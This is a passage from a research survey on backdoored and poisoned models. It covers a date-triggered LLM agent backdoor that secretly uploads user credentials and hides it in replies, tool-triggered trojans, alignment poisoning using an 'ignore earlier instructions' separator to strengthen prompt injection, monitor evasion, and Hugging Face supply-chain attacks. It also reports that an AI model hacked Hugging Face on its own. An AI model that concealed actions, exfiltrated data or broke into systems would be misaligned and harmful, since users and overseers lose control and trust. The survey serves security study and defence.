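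An attacker who uses the date as a trigger doesn't need to insert it into the input, because many systems state the date in the instructions they give the model at the start of a conversation. The backdoor in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) relies on this. The attacker publishes a model for software work but does not control the user's prompts, the system the model runs in or any monitoring.

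They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks by running commands, and made two versions of each. One gave a year before 2026 and contained only the commands the task needed. The other gave the year as 2026 and contained one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to storage outside the user's control. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on both versions. As a control, they trained further copies of the models on the clean conversations alone.

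The test used 1,000 new requests, each given once with an earlier year and once with 2026. When the year was 2026, the poisoned models issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests. When it was earlier, they did so on at most 0.6%, and the control models never did. Poisoned and control models had similar accuracy on ordinary requests, between 87% and 90%.

In this test, the poisoned models never mentioned the upload in their replies, although nobody had trained them specifically to conceal it. The training replies came from the clean conversations, which contained no upload. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave an original, untuned model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. In 95% to 97% of cases, the malicious command appeared alongside the one the user needed, which makes it harder to spot.

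In 161 further training runs, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor. Among the models that did acquire one, 31 of 36 almost never issued the malicious command on earlier dates if the clean examples were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 models had a trigger this precise. The rest often issued the command at the wrong time, which would help a developer catch them.

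These results cover two sizes of one model family, one trigger and one malicious command, but they show that an adversary doesn't need access to inputs, at least where the host system gives the model the date. A date trigger gives the adversary less control, because it affects every user at once and the adversary cannot cancel it or reserve it for one victim. A developer can also test for this trigger easily by changing the date, if they think to do so.

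### When the model activates itself

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes a language model that carries out a hidden action whenever it finds a certain common tool available, and otherwise behaves normally. The adversary does not have to send it an input or wait for a date they picked, because deploying the model as an agent with that tool is enough to trigger the action.

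Read strictly, the three-step threat model doesn't cover this case. In Pang and colleagues' model, the adversary crafts inputs while the system is running, but here the adversary does nothing after publishing the poisoned model. The definition of a poisoned model still applies. The target set $\mathcal{T}$ contains every conversation in which the tool is available, the desired output is the hidden action, and the change to the input is zero.

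The limit on side effects is hard to apply here, though. The model meets this limit if the reference set consists of plain conversations without tools. But in a deployed agent that always has the tool, almost every new conversation is a target, so very little ordinary use remains to compare. The attack then stays hidden only if developers test the model without the tool and deploy it with the tool.

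It makes sense to keep the first two steps, forging the model and getting it reused, and to treat the crafted input as optional. Without that input, two of the six conditions for a successful attack change: delivery becomes trivial and staying unnoticed becomes harder. A developer who tried the model with its real tools would set off the attack on the first run, and could catch it by recording the model's actions as well as reading its replies. Such an attack suits someone who wants credentials from anyone who downloads the model, but is no use to someone who wants one false diagnosis for one patient.

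A backdoor can also activate by accident. If the trigger is a red mug, any red mug on the workbench may activate it, and *BadVLA* warns that commonplace objects could act as triggers unintentionally. This may be as dangerous for the robot's owner as a deliberate attack, and it is a nuisance for the adversary because unexplained failures can prompt an investigation.

### What the triggered system is able to do

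The same network and trigger can do different amounts of harm, depending on what the host system does with the model's output. The lesion classifier can only choose one of three labels. If a dermatologist examines every patient anyway, a false "epidermal" label may waste a few minutes, but if the clinic sends patients home based on the label, a patient may die.

An agent's output can be an action. *Agents of Chaos* lists things a backdoor may affect, including planning, running commands, changing stored memory and sending data out. A false memory could keep misleading the agent after the trigger is gone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* adds that harm can arise from a combination of actions that are each authorised. For example, an agent may legitimately need to read customer records and send emails, but it could leak the records by emailing them.

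Controlling a long action is harder than changing a label. In one of the simulated robot tests by Huang and colleagues, an older attack made the robot fail its own task in 94.2% of trials but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%. That is enough for sabotage, but not for an attacker who wants the robot to move a particular object. A high attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which outcome the researchers counted.

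Developers can limit the damage by restricting what the system may do. An agent without internet access cannot send stolen data directly to an outside server, and an agent that cannot read passwords cannot reveal them. These restrictions work even if nobody knows that the model is poisoned or what the trigger is. They don't help with the lesion classifier, which only outputs a label, so that label needs a second opinion before anyone acts on it.

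Restrictions must also leave the agent able to do its job. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent with no outside network access might still delete data, change permissions or email sensitive material through an approved connection. An attacker who knows what kind of work the agent does can choose a harmful action from those the work requires.

The developer can also have a person or a program check each action before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that users who see a long run of correct commands will start approving them automatically, but they give no data on how often this happens.

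The automated alternative has two stages. A small classifier looks at each command by itself, and a language model then reads the conversation around the most suspicious ones to decide whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 commands, this monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, with an average delay of about half a second. But all the malicious commands were copies of the same upload, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a theft disguised as normal work, such as an email to a customer.

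## What the adversary gains by combining the two attacks

Projected gradient descent can find small changes that make an unpoisoned network misclassify an image, so an adversary who can alter a running system's inputs may seem to have no reason to poison its model. The search requires the network's parameters, but when a system reuses a public model, the adversary can often get them by downloading that model. Fine-tuning will have changed the parameters to some degree, but that is a problem for a poisoner too.

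An attacker can sometimes find a single trigger that works on many images without poisoning the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes "natural backdoors", small patterns that work like planted triggers in networks that nobody has poisoned. The tests included five image networks trained to resist adversarial inputs. In the lightly protected ones, one search method consistently found a pattern with a success rate above 70%. In those with much stronger protection, the pattern had to be far larger than a planted trigger.

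To be worth adding, poisoning has to offer the adversary something that altered inputs alone do not. Pang and colleagues tested this by letting the adversary change the model and the input together. They found that the combined attack needed smaller changes than either attack alone, and that it still worked after retraining had made the network resistant to ordinary adversarial inputs.

### Three aims in one equation

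The joint attack combines the search for an altered input with the search for a poisoned model:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_\circ\in\mathcal{T}}\Big[\min_{x}\; \ell\big(F(x;\theta),\,t_{x_\circ}\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-x_\circ\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathbb{E}_{x'\in\mathcal{R}}\big[\,|F(x';\theta)-F(x';\theta_\circ)|\,\big]\le\delta.$$

The inner minimization finds the best altered version of each target image for a given model, and the outer one finds the model for which those altered images work best. The loss $\ell$ measures efficacy, or how reliably the network gives the false answer. The limit $\epsilon$ preserves fidelity, and $\delta$ preserves specificity, the model's normal behaviour on non-target inputs.

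The adversary cannot fully achieve efficacy, fidelity and specificity at once. To cause a false answer, the adversary must change the image, which reduces fidelity, or the model, which reduces specificity. Combining the two attacks lets the adversary choose how much fidelity and how much specificity to give up for a fixed level of efficacy.

Setting one of the limits to zero gives the simpler attacks. If $\delta=0$ and there is one target, the adversary can only change the image, which is the ordinary adversarial attack, although strictly $\delta=0$ only rules out different predictions on the reference set. If $\epsilon=0$, the adversary can only poison the model. A backdoor is the case in which every target receives the same change and the same false class.

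Pang and colleagues solved the equation approximately in two alternating steps. They adjusted the image by projected gradient descent while holding the model fixed, then held the image fixed while retraining the model on its original data mixed with copies of the altered image. They repeated this until the results settled, which usually took fewer than 20 rounds.

### How the two changes trade off

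The experiments used four image collections: CIFAR10 (small pictures of things such as aeroplanes), a 20-class part of ImageNet, the ISIC photographs of skin lesions and the GTSRB traffic signs. The lesion classifier was ResNet101, a standard 101-layer image network, and the other three were ResNet18, the 18-layer version. From each collection, Pang and colleagues took 1,000 test images as targets and picked a class at random for each. They used the remaining test images to measure side effects. An attack succeeded if the network assigned the chosen class a probability above a set threshold, such as 90%.

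| Images | Classes | Accuracy of the genuine network | Drop in accuracy from poisoning alone (90% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 95.23% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | 94.56% | 3.83% |
| ISIC skin lesions | 7 | 88.18% | 1.62% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 43 | 99.12% | 0.27% |

Fidelity loss and specificity loss are both scaled from 0 to 1 so that they can be compared. A fidelity loss of 1 is the change to the image that an attack on inputs alone needs, and a specificity loss of 1 is the disruption that poisoning alone causes.

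On the traffic signs, a fidelity loss of 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. An adversary who made a twentieth of the usual change to the image could avoid nearly half of the poisoning's side effects. Conversely, on CIFAR10, accepting a tenth of the side effects reduced the necessary change to the image by 37%. Pang and colleagues call this the leverage effect.

However, these are shares of losses that were often small to begin with. Poisoning alone lowered the traffic-sign network's accuracy by 0.27%, so avoiding half of that loss preserves about 13 correct answers per 10,000 images, a difference a developer would hardly notice. On the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83%, avoiding a similar share would do more to keep the attack hidden.

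Pang and colleagues also fixed the fidelity and specificity losses and measured the network's confidence in the adversary's class. On the lesion images, changing the image alone, with a fidelity loss of 0.2, gave that class an average probability of about 25%. Poisoning the network alone, with a specificity loss of 0.2, gave about 40%. The joint attack, with both losses at 0.2, gave more than 80%. On all four collections, the joint attack could reach 100%, while neither change alone reached 90% even with its loss at 1. They call this the amplification effect.

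The joint attack uses both budgets, so it should do better than either attack alone. Pang and colleagues say that it also beats a simple combination of the two, but the figures they give for comparison, 25% and 40%, are for each attack alone. Adding them does not give a fair benchmark, because the same change in a network's logits moves a probability much less near 0 or 1 than near 0.5.

The combined effect is easier to judge in odds than in probabilities. Suppose the genuine network gives the adversary's class a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. Changing only the image raises the odds about sixfold, to 1 to 3, and poisoning only the network raises them about thirteenfold, to 2 to 3. If neither attack strengthened the other, the two effects would multiply, giving odds of about 4 to 1, or 81%. The 5% is an assumption, not a figure from the paper, and averages over many images don't combine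 this neatly. Still, a result of just over 80% is only weak evidence that the two attacks reinforce each other. It does show that an adversary who can make both changes can achieve much more with small budgets.

### When the developer hardens the network

Adversarial training is one of the main defences against altered inputs. The developer repeatedly searches for inputs that fool the current network, then trains the network to classify them correctly. If this worked as well against the joint attack as it does against altered inputs alone, an adversary would gain little by also poisoning the model when the developer uses this defence.

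Pang and colleagues retrained their poisoned models in this way and then attacked them. On the lesion images, the ordinary attack succeeded less than 40% of the time, even with the largest change they allowed. The joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time with a much smaller change. They describe the difference between the two changes as two orders of magnitude, but their table gives limits of 0.03 and 0.001, a factor of 30.

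The ordinary attack's limit on changes to the input was 15 times the joint attack's on CIFAR10 and 4 times on the ImageNet subset. On the traffic signs, both attacks had the same limit of 0.03, so that test can't show whether poisoning allows a smaller change.

This result answers the opening objection better than the savings in side effects do. The adversary made the altered images before the retraining, so they didn't need the hardened network's parameters. Retraining was a sensible precaution against adversarial inputs, but it protected the system much better against ordinary attackers than against the adversary who had forged the model. Pang and colleagues had not adapted the poisoning to the retraining, and they suggest that an adversary who anticipated this defence could do better still. But they tested only one form of retraining, and a developer could train against larger or different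 changes.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives an extreme theoretical example of this advantage. It describes a backdoor built on digital signatures, which let a key's owner sign a message in a way others cannot forge. Without the secret key, finding inputs that fool the network would take an infeasible amount of computation, so only the person who planted the backdoor could use the attack.

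Poisoning the model also makes triggers more effective. Pang and colleagues rebuilt the backdoor attack of Liu and colleagues, which calculates the trigger before retraining the network, and compared it with a joint version that alternates between the two steps. To keep the comparison fair, they used the original training data for both versions. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, the joint version's success rate was 39 percentage points higher. On CIFAR10, with a smaller and less transparent trigger, it was 36 points higher. They attribute the difference to retraining, which can shift which internal units the trigger activates, so that a trigger calculated beforehand no longer fits the finished network. Adjusting the trigger and the model together also lets an adversary shape both to evade particular detectors.

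### Why a small change to the image saves so much

Pang and colleagues explain the leverage effect with geometry. They treat every possible image as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, where a boundary separates the images the network classifies as malignant from those it classifies as benign. The target image lies on the malignant side, at a distance $h$ from the boundary. An ordinary adversarial attack moves the image across the boundary, while poisoning moves the boundary past the image, which creates a bulge. Any other image inside the bulge changes class too, so the bulge's volume measures the side effects.

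The calculation assumes that the boundary was flat before the attack, that the bulge is a cap sliced off a sphere, and that images are spread evenly throughout the bulge. The sphere's radius depends on the network, because a more complex network can bend its boundary more sharply.

Now suppose the adversary first moves the image a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary. The bulge then only has to be $(1-z)h$ high. A lower cap is also narrower, and in a space with many dimensions this narrowing has a large effect. At a depth $s$ below the top of a shallow cap, the width is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. The slice at that depth has $d-1$ dimensions, so its volume is proportional to $s^{(d-1)/2}$. Adding up the slices gives a total volume proportional to the cap's height to the power $(d+1)/2$. The share of side effects that remains is therefore about

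$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}.$$

Pang and colleagues plotted their exact formula for $d=50$. At $z=0.1$, the approximation then gives $0.9^{25.5}$, or about 0.07. Moving the image a tenth of the way therefore removes about 93% of the side effects, a percentage roughly nine times that of the distance moved. In two dimensions, the same move would remove only 15%. The approximation and these numbers are not in the paper, where Pang and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, the percentage of side effects removed always exceeds the percentage of the distance moved.

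The measured effects were smaller than the approximation predicts for 50 dimensions. A fidelity loss of 0.05 should remove about 73% of the side effects, but on the traffic signs it removed a little over 48%. Accepting a tenth of the side effects should reduce the change to the image by about 91%, but on CIFAR10 the reduction was 37%. Using the real number of dimensions makes the fit worse. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with $d$ that large the formula predicts that even a tiny change to the image would remove practically all side effects. Real images are not spread evenly through the space of possible pixel values, and a network's boundary need not be flat. The approximation therefore explains why the trade favours the adversary, but it can't be used to predict the size of the gain.

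*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a related trade-off for an attacker who can only poison part of the training data. If the attacker alters a fraction $\pi$ of one class's examples, the necessary trigger strength scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in a model that fits a linear rule to fixed features, so poisoning a hundredth as many examples requires a trigger ten times stronger. In a model that adapts its features during training, as modern networks do, the strength scales as $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the trigger only has to be about three times stronger.

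The difference arises because the second model learns a detector for the trigger. The detector's response grows with the square of the trigger's strength, and training makes the detector's weight proportional to the same square, so the effect on the output grows with the fourth power of the strength, compared with the second power in the linear model. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly falls in either model, since the loss is at most proportional to $\pi^2$ when $\pi$ is small.

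The exact results are for a single artificial neuron and data with a bell-shaped distribution. Most of the tests on image collections used artificial points with the same averages and spread as the images, though Seddik and Seddik also trained networks with fixed and with adaptable features and found a difference in the same direction. They suggest that the theory may explain why Souly and colleagues needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents for models of all sizes. That link is doubtful because, in both formulas, a trigger of fixed strength requires a fixed fraction of poisoned data, so the number of poisoned documents would grow with the training set.

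### What the joint attack demands

To attack a single image with both methods, the adversary needs access to it twice, once before forging the model and again before the image reaches the running system.

Pang and colleagues studied only adversaries who want a particular wrong answer and know the network's parameters. An adversary who forged the model knows its parameters at first, but loses some of that knowledge when a developer fine-tunes it or attaches a new classifier. The retraining test gives some evidence that the attack can survive such changes, but the developer in that test kept the same task and classes, which developers who reuse a model often change.

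All four networks were also image classifiers with between 7 and 43 classes. The geometric argument isn't specific to images, but it only holds if the adversary can move an input a small distance towards a boundary. An adversary can change a pixel value by 1%, but there is no equally obvious way to make such a small change to a word.

### Whether robust networks are easier to backdoor

Pang and colleagues applied adversarial training to models that were already poisoned. Other researchers have studied honest developers who use adversarial training from the start, on data someone else has poisoned. Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training made the backdoor problem worse.

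In one study, researchers added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, all from the attacker's target class, and left the correct labels in place. This is a weak attack because a network can learn the class without the sticker. On ImageNet, its success rate rose from 3.9% after ordinary training to 65.4% after adversarial training. The rate rose from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR10 and from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Even with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR10, adversarial training raised the success rate from 31.1% to 69.8%.

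Weng and colleagues explain this by the features each network uses. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that predict the class but that a small change can destroy. Adversarial training teaches it to ignore these and use features that survive small changes, like shapes that people can also recognise. A sticker that always appears with one class survives them very well. The reviewers' summary released by NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, recommended the narrower claim that robust networks are more likely to pick up triggers that agree with the labels, rather than the claim that two kinds of security conflict in general.

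Other experiments support the narrower reading. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor that worked 100% of the time after ordinary training worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network also made more errors on its training data when more of that data was poisoned, and a developer could notice those errors and suspect poisoning.

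Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the effect of adversarial training on a backdoor depends largely on which changes the developer trains against. They first trained against the usual kind, small changes to pixel values, on CIFAR10 images with a checkerboard patch as the trigger. As they raised the limit on these changes, the backdoor at first became more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found. At a limit of 12/255 per pixel value, it worked every time. At 16/255 it almost stopped working, but the network's accuracy on clean images had fallen to about 70%.

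Training against spatial changes, which shift pixels instead of altering their values, did much better. It reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 84.2%. Gao and colleagues suspect that shifting distorts the patch so the network cannot learn it. The same training did not work well against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but training against small changes to pixel values cut that attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. A developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of training. Across seven attacks, this reduced the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4% and average accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%.

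*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes the experimental literature as showing that models robust to certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. The cautious wording is justified, because the results of Gao and colleagues changed so much with the kind of training. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that researchers had still done little to find the underlying connection between the two attacks.

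In all of these training experiments, the developer controls the training and the attacker only supplies data. An adversary who publishes a finished model gains much less from the conflict that Weng and colleagues found, because the publisher can use false labels and as many poisoned examples as necessary to plant a reliable backdoor with ordinary training. The publisher can also skip any defence that would have removed the backdoor. For someone choosing a model to download, good scores against adversarial inputs are therefore no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

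### The combination in language models

For language models, the closest counterpart to an altered image is an injected instruction. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning makes a model more likely to obey such instructions in general. They poisoned alignment, the stage of training that teaches a model to respond as people want.

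Each poisoned example joined two unrelated requests with a separator and trained the model to answer only the second. The separator was a short text saying that the first task was finished and that the model should ignore earlier instructions. Shao and colleagues added 100 of these examples to 1,000 ordinary ones, then tested the models on 49 pairings of an original task with an injected one, such as detecting spam and summarising a text. The poisoned examples did not use these test tasks.

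Llama-3-8b-Instruct's average score rose from 0.37 after clean training to 0.70 after poisoned training on a strict measure, which requires the model to carry out the injected task and abandon the original one. Three other open models scored between 0.21 and 0.40 after clean training, and poisoned training raised their scores by 0.06 to 0.26. Poisoning barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3 scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad exam, after clean training and 63.6% after poisoned training, while its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.6% to 75.3%.

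When Shao and colleagues trained Llama-3 on a second set of alignment data with a conventional backdoor that used a fixed trigger word, the model did not become more susceptible to injections. Using the separator as the fixed trigger raised the strict score by 0.11, compared with 0.27 for their method on the same data. Their method also made the model more likely to obey injections that used other separators, so the attacker could reword an injection later and would not need to choose an exact phrase before the model's release.

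The opening objection also applies to language models, since plain injections often worked on clean ones. On a looser measure, which counts an injection as successful even if the model also does the user's task, the success rate against Llama-3 rose only from 0.56 to 0.71. Much of the gain on the strict measure therefore came from the model dropping the user's task, which a user might well notice.

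Shao and colleagues assume an attacker who plants examples in somebody else's alignment data, but a malicious publisher could run the same training and release the result. They report that aligning a model took about 0.7 GPU-hours on average. Unlike Pang and colleagues, they used fixed texts as separators and did not adjust the wording and the model together. Their results show that poisoning can make altered inputs more effective in language models, but they did not measure whether it also lets the attacker make those inputs harder to spot.

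## How a poisoned model enters a system: development and maintenance

The attacks described so far start with the poisoned model already in the system. According to Ji and colleagues, developers might put it there during development, when they first pick their models, or during maintenance, when they replace a clean model with a poisoned update.

A team building a new system usually has several versions of a model to choose from. VGG, a popular image network, came with 11, 13, 16 or 19 layers, and anyone can publish another variant on a model hub. Ji and colleagues say that developers under pressure to release a product often lack the time to examine the candidates, and often lack effective tools as well. A team can also install a poisoned model without choosing it, as part of a larger model that combines several networks.

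An adversary can attack a system without supplying most of it. Ji and colleagues attacked a car-steering system that used three feature extractors to process three images of each scene. When the adversary supplied one extractor and targeted one of the images, the squared error of the steering angle was 0.22, more than ten times the error on other scenes. When the adversary supplied all three extractors and targeted all three images, the error was 0.67.

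A poisoned model can also enter a system during maintenance. Publishers release new versions of their models as more data becomes available, and fitting a new version properly usually means retraining the whole system. Ji and colleagues think this tempts developers to swap in the new version without inspecting it closely.

Testing a model at adoption does not protect against a poisoned update. Suppose the clinic in the skin-lesion example spends a month testing a clean feature extractor and finds nothing wrong. A year later, the publisher releases a poisoned version under the same name. The clinic's tests were sound, but they did not cover the new file. A patient adversary can publish a clean model first, let it build up a reputation, and poison only the update. To be safe, the clinic would have to repeat its tests for every new version.

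Model hubs also make updates easy to miss. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that a model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, a collection of files that its owner can change. Developers' code refers to it by author and model name, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. Unless the code also specifies a version, a program that downloads the model each time it starts will use whatever the repository contains at that moment, and nobody has to approve the change.

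### Three kinds of adversary

In the simplest case, the adversary publishes a poisoned model under their own account. They can also impersonate a publisher that developers trust, for example by copying a company's description and using a similar account name. Or they can gain access to a trusted publisher's account, or to the hub's own systems, and alter the genuine model.

Developers can download only from well-known publishers, and can avoid most impostors by reading the account name carefully. Neither habit protects them from a tamperer, because the altered model is in the trusted publisher's own repository. Tampering is harder, though, because the adversary must first gain unauthorized access to that repository.

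Most of the known incidents on Hugging Face involve impostors and unknown publishers. The harmful part was usually a program or a piece of text packaged with the model, rather than poisoned weights. These incidents still show that a stranger's upload can reach many people's computers. An attacker who relies on code needs the victim to run it only once, so the upload doesn't have to contain a working model, whereas a poisoned model has to be good enough for a developer to keep.

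### Fake versions of well-known models

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account called Open-OSS then published a repository with the same name and nearly the same description, and instructed users to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, dates the discovery to 7 May in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

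The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fake repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. HiddenLayer believed these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. If so, they don't show how many people ran the script. But a developer comparing variants may well treat downloads as a sign of quality, and an attacker seems to have inflated the count in less than a day.

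The script looked up a command on a public website and ran it. Because the data-stealing program was not in the script itself, the attackers could switch to a different program without changing the repository. Six other repositories, all from another account, used a similar script. Their names referred to well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

A longer campaign began in September 2026, when attackers presented malicious uploads as small test versions of Qwen2, an older version of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen language models. They hoped to attract people who run models on servers with graphics processors. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises the original investigation by the security company Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts.

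The attack worked only if the user had enabled the trust_remote_code setting, which lets Python code supplied with a model run on the computer that loads it. The attackers' code ran before any model loaded and installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for them. Some versions also gave them remote access to the machine.

The most popular of these repositories contained no neural network, yet it had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto Security warned that the download count does not show how many servers were infected, and estimated that the attackers' main wallet had received about $5,000. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not for harmful behaviour in Python code. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared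 within days.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a smaller case from March. The supposed model was a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days. When it was discovered, each of the hub's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet examined it.

An impostor with a poisoned network would have some advantages over these attackers. The impostor could start from a copy of the genuine model, so the poisoned version would work about as well as the original and the developer would have no reason to discard it. It would also need no script or special setting, so a scanner that looks for harmful code would find nothing.

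### A model that changes after release

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) gives the clearest example of a delayed attack. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two accounts, and by the next day those models had 2,428 downloads in total.

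An account called Mir2k had published two of the five malicious models, both advertised as uncensored. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November. Mir2k had added a Windows program after the weights in each file. The program lets an attacker control the computer remotely, but it did nothing by itself because software that runs models never reads that part of the file.

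The chat templates were clean at first. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a command for the user to copy and run, which would extract the hidden program and start it. As with other altered templates, the network itself was not poisoned in the strict sense.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies from before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the instruction that starts it. Someone who read the template on 24 November and found it harmless would have received a different template under the same name if they downloaded the model again two days later, but not if they kept the earlier copy. ThreatRoundup gives 1,488 downloads for one model and 458 for the other, but these totals include downloads from before and after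 the change, so they don't show how many people received the harmful template.

Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected other developers to release, presumably to fill them once people started searching for those names. An adversary who does this can have a fake ready as soon as the real model comes out, when developers have had little time to learn which account is the right one.

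The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and aimed them at agents. If the user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The user would have supplied this trigger without any help from the attacker. Malspark could not recover the script, so the attack's final effect is unknown.

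Other reports confirm part of this account. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, and that a separate check put the final count at 2,807 downloads. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, also reports the removal and the higher count, but gives Malspark as the source. Hugging Face's decision makes it much more likely that the repositories were malicious, but the analysis of the hidden program comes from Malspark, and the news reports repeat it without testing it. Faisal also found that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models.

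The scan found five malicious repositories among more than three million by searching for suspicious templates and for extra data at the end of files. It did not run the models, so it could not have found a backdoor in their weights. The count is therefore not an estimate of how many poisoned models the hub contains.

### Taking over a trusted name

An impostor can sometimes use a publisher's real name instead of a similar-looking one. Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name. The new owner could then upload a model to the address that other people's code still used.

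They illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. DentalAI deletes its account, and programs that request the model start to fail. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a poisoned model at the model's old address. The programs work again, which may relieve some of their owners.

The attack is harder to notice if another company has bought DentalAI and taken over its models. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nothing fails when DentalAI deletes its account. Once the attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the developers' unchanged code loads the attacker's model instead, with no interruption to alert them.

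Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial platforms that let customers use models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google still listed as verified although their publishers no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing their own program and deployed it through Google's service. The program gave them access to the isolated environment where the model ran. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

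Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, which Google's scan does not protect because it covers only Google's own catalogue. Their demonstration used code rather than poisoned weights, but both attacks rely on the platform accepting a stranger's model because the name matches, as it did in the demonstration.

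The impostor in this attack does not break into anything. There is much less evidence about tamperers. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that an AI model OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own in July 2026. This makes tampering with a hub more than a theoretical possibility, but a break-in alone is not evidence that the intruder changed any model files, and whether it did remains an open question. A developer who had recorded a model's hash (a fingerprint of its contents) before July could at least check whether that model had changed by comparing the recorded hash with the current file's hash.

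### How a flaw spreads to other models

Developers who fine-tune, merge or compress a downloaded model often publish the result, and other developers then build on it. Each derived model has its own page and often a different publisher, so the people who use it may never see a warning posted on the original model's page.

A harmful script reaches a derived model only if that model's publisher copies the script. But a derived model can inherit a backdoor in the parameters without anyone copying a suspicious file, provided the backdoor survives the changes made to the original model.

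In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code and the histories of other models for reuse of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as of January 2026. Only 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) were recorded as the base for a fine-tuned model, but those 136 had 419 descendants, with 22,963 downloads in total. Of the descendants, 43 were also flagged.

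Four popular models account for about half of the total. YOLO11, an object-detection model from Ultralytics, had 100 direct descendants, and the next three models that Nguyen and colleagues name had 50, 32 and 24. An adversary who wants a flaw to spread would therefore do better to get it into one popular model than to publish many obscure ones.

The database flags models for several reasons, including file formats that could let code run, so these figures are not a count of poisoned models. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is a test model from Hugging Face itself. The 43 flagged descendants are also a poor measure of how many inherited a problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the 24 descendants of distilbert-student, a text classifier, had not been scanned, and only four had switched to a safer file format.

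The count of 419 depends on publishers naming the model they started from. Publishers may forget to do this, or have a malicious reason not to. Nguyen and colleagues counted only fine-tuned models, so merges and compressed copies would add to the spread.

Nguyen and colleagues also found references to 3,757 flagged models in 5,040 public code repositories, and to 657 in applications running on Hugging Face. One flagged model, Distilbert-student, appeared in 449 code repositories, five of which published container images (ready-to-run software packages) that contained the model. If Hugging Face removed a poisoned model, the copies in such packages would remain, and somebody would have to find and replace each one.

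### Fixed versions and hashes

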